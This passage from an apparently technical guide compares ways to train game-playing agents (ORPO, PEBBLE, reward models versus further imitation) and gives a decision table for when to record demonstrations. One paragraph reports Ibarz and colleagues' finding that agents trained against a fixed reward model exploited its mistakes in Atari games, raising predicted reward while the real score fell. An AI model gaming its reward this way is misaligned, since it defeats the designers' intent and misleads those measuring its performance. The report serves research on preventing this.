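The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the response's average probability per token, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. If p is 0.4 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser, the odds are 0.67 and 0.25. The winner's odds are 2.7 times as high, which gives a comparison loss of about 0.32. Raising the winner's probability to 0.6 would reduce this to 0.15.

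ORPO needs no separate fine-tuning stage or reference model, but it still learns by imitating the winning responses, which serve as demonstrations. In comparisons scored by a reward model rather than by people, its outputs consistently beat those of models trained by fine-tuning alone or by standard preference-based reinforcement learning, and its advantage over DPO grew with model size. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* warns that methods of this kind add settings that are crucial to performance and hard to get right.

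ORPO suits a designer who already has preference pairs in which the preferred run is good enough to copy. It is a poor choice if the preferred run is only the better of two bad ones, which will often happen when a weak policy produces both.

*PEBBLE* (2021) replaces demonstrations with unsupervised exploration. The agent first earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, with no task or human feedback. People then compare short stretches of its behaviour, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the new reward. Whenever the reward model changes, the program rescores the agent's earlier experience so that it remains useful.

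Training an agent to explore before collecting preferences is meant to give people behaviour worth comparing, because an agent that acts at random visits few situations and does nothing coherent. This could help with a task that nobody can demonstrate, such as controlling an unusual robot body. It seems less promising for a game like Bleeding Edge, where an agent could keep finding new views without learning to play like a person, and where a base policy pre-trained on human play already provides more relevant variety.

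### Why a reward can teach more than further imitation

With a fixed dataset, it is not obvious why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning should beat training the policy directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Sampling more outputs from the policy adds no new human judgements either.

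Under ideal conditions, the two routes provably lead to the same policy. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of scores, and both training procedures must find the best possible solution. This holds for any number of comparisons.

A designer might try to get more from demonstrations by treating each one as the winner against one of the policy's own runs. In the simplest version of this method, the average update is provably identical to that of ordinary fine-tuning. For example, suppose a policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. Pushing down whichever action it just took lowers the score for left by 0.2 in 80% of cases and raises it by 0.8 in the other 20%. These changes average to zero, which leaves only the push towards the demonstration.

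In practice, reinforcement learning often does better, and Swamy and colleagues think this is because many tasks are easier to judge than to perform. A reward model for the right jumppad only has to detect whether the agent got there, so it needs less data than a policy that has to learn the turns, camera movements and recoveries to get there from every spawn point. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that score well under this simple reward model, which rules out many that fit the original data but behave badly elsewhere.

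Their experiments used language models that summarised online posts, and applied the same optimisation method to both routes. They found evidence against three other explanations: that reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting policy, that sampling from the current policy makes the computation easier, and that reward models can use a wider range of data. They could not rule these out completely, but favour their own account because they found the least evidence against it.

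The argument applies to game agents only in part:

| Assumption | In a game |
|---|---|
| Judging is easier than performing | Likely for reaching a place; less certain for long-term strategy, where a judge may need expert skill |
| Reinforcement learning can find the policies the judge favours | False when the policy almost never reaches the goal, as with the right jumppad |
| The agent already knows what each action does | True for text, where an action only adds a token; false in a game, where the agent can also learn from the consequences |
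| One score can explain every preference | Doubtful when several people judge, as the researchers acknowledge |

Because of the second difference, the agent still needs demonstrations even with a good reward model. The third difference favours reinforcement learning in games, since the agent learns from its own runs how to recover from mistakes as well as what people prefer.

The process-diagram results fit the account. With fine-tuning alone, Llama produced 36 valid diagrams out of 105, and reinforcement learning on the same examples raised this to 102. But the reward also used 38 measures of diagram quality, which gave the model information that the examples may not have conveyed. The gain is good evidence that judging by rules is useful, but it is not a clean test of the theory.

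### Returning for more demonstrations

Preference training can reveal a missing skill that earlier tests did not detect. Judges may keep choosing between two failures, or the agent may improve from most starting positions but stay stuck at one. More comparisons are unlikely to help if the judges never see the desired behaviour.

Before recording demonstrations, the designer should count how often the behaviour occurs from the position where the agent struggles. If each rollout takes time c and shows the behaviour with probability p, finding one good example takes about c/p. Recording is worthwhile when a demonstration takes less time than that. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to record a ten-second demonstration and ten seconds to watch a rollout. Recording is then faster if the behaviour appears in fewer than a third of runs. At 1%, finding 40 examples would mean watching about 4,000 runs,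 which would take about 11 hours, while recording 40 would take 20 minutes.

If a program can check whether a run succeeded, nobody has to watch the runs, so sampling from the agent may be cheaper than collecting demonstrations even when the behaviour is rare. Another advantage is that the agent's own successes use only actions it can already perform.

Several language-model methods return to demonstrations automatically. Jiang and colleagues describe ReLIFT, which alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the hardest questions. Another imitates demonstrations when the policy is doing badly and switches to reinforcement learning once performance passes a threshold. Others give the policy the beginning of an expert's answer and let it finish. In a game, the equivalent would be to start the agent partway along the difficult route and move the starting point back as the agent improves.

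Fine-tuning an agent again after reinforcement learning can undo other skills. Wang and colleagues trained their model on mathematics, search, online customer service and instruction-following in turn, then tried three ways to restore what it had forgotten. The table gives scores on one test for each skill.

| Method | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
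| After all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuning again on specialists' successful runs | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Correcting the model's own outputs | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then a separate adapter for each skill | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

The second round of fine-tuning restored mathematics and search skills but badly damaged instruction-following, even though the new data included successful examples of all four skills. Fine-tuning typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did, which may help explain the damage. Correcting the model's own outputs did less harm. In this method, the model writes an answer, and an earlier version that was good at the task supplies better probabilities for each token. The adapters worked best overall, but the program has to identify which skill the current task requires.

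For a small game agent, it is usually safer to add the new demonstrations to the original set, fine-tune the base policy again and repeat the later steps. This would take little more than a day in Bleeding Edge.

The old comparisons are still useful, but the new policy also needs comparisons of its own behavior. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained from scratch against a finished, unchanging reward model learned to exploit its mistakes in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Their predicted reward rose while their real score fell. The problem did not persist when people or the scoring program kept adding comparisons during training.

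### A decision table

The success rate in the table below is the share of base-policy runs that show the wanted behaviour, measured from the starting position where that behaviour is rarest. The cut-offs are rough, but at 1% a group of eight runs will rarely contain a success to reinforce, while at 20% most groups will contain at least one.

When the choice is close, it is worth training one agent with a short fine-tuning stage and one without, then comparing them after reinforcement learning, because scores taken straight after fine-tuning can be misleading.

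| Base policy's success rate | Cost of demonstrations | Cost of rollouts | Ease of judging | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Low or moderate | Any | Easy | Fine-tune first, then use preferences or another reward |
| Below 1% | Too high, or nobody can do the task | Low | Easy | Let the agent explore, then collect preferences |
| Below 1% | Too high | High | Any | Find a better base policy or an easier version of the task |
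| 1% to 20% | Low | Any | Easy | Fine-tune briefly on a few varied demonstrations, then use preferences or another reward |
| 1% to 20% | High | Low | Easy | Try reinforcement learning directly, and add demonstrations if it stalls |
| Above 20% | Any | Low | Easy | Skip the stage |
| Above 20% | Good preferred responses already exist | High | Already done | Use a one-step method such as ORPO |
| Any | Low | Any | Hard | Use demonstrations alone, all in the wanted style |
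| High overall, but near zero from one position | Low | Any | Easy | Record demonstrations there, fine-tune again and collect new comparisons |
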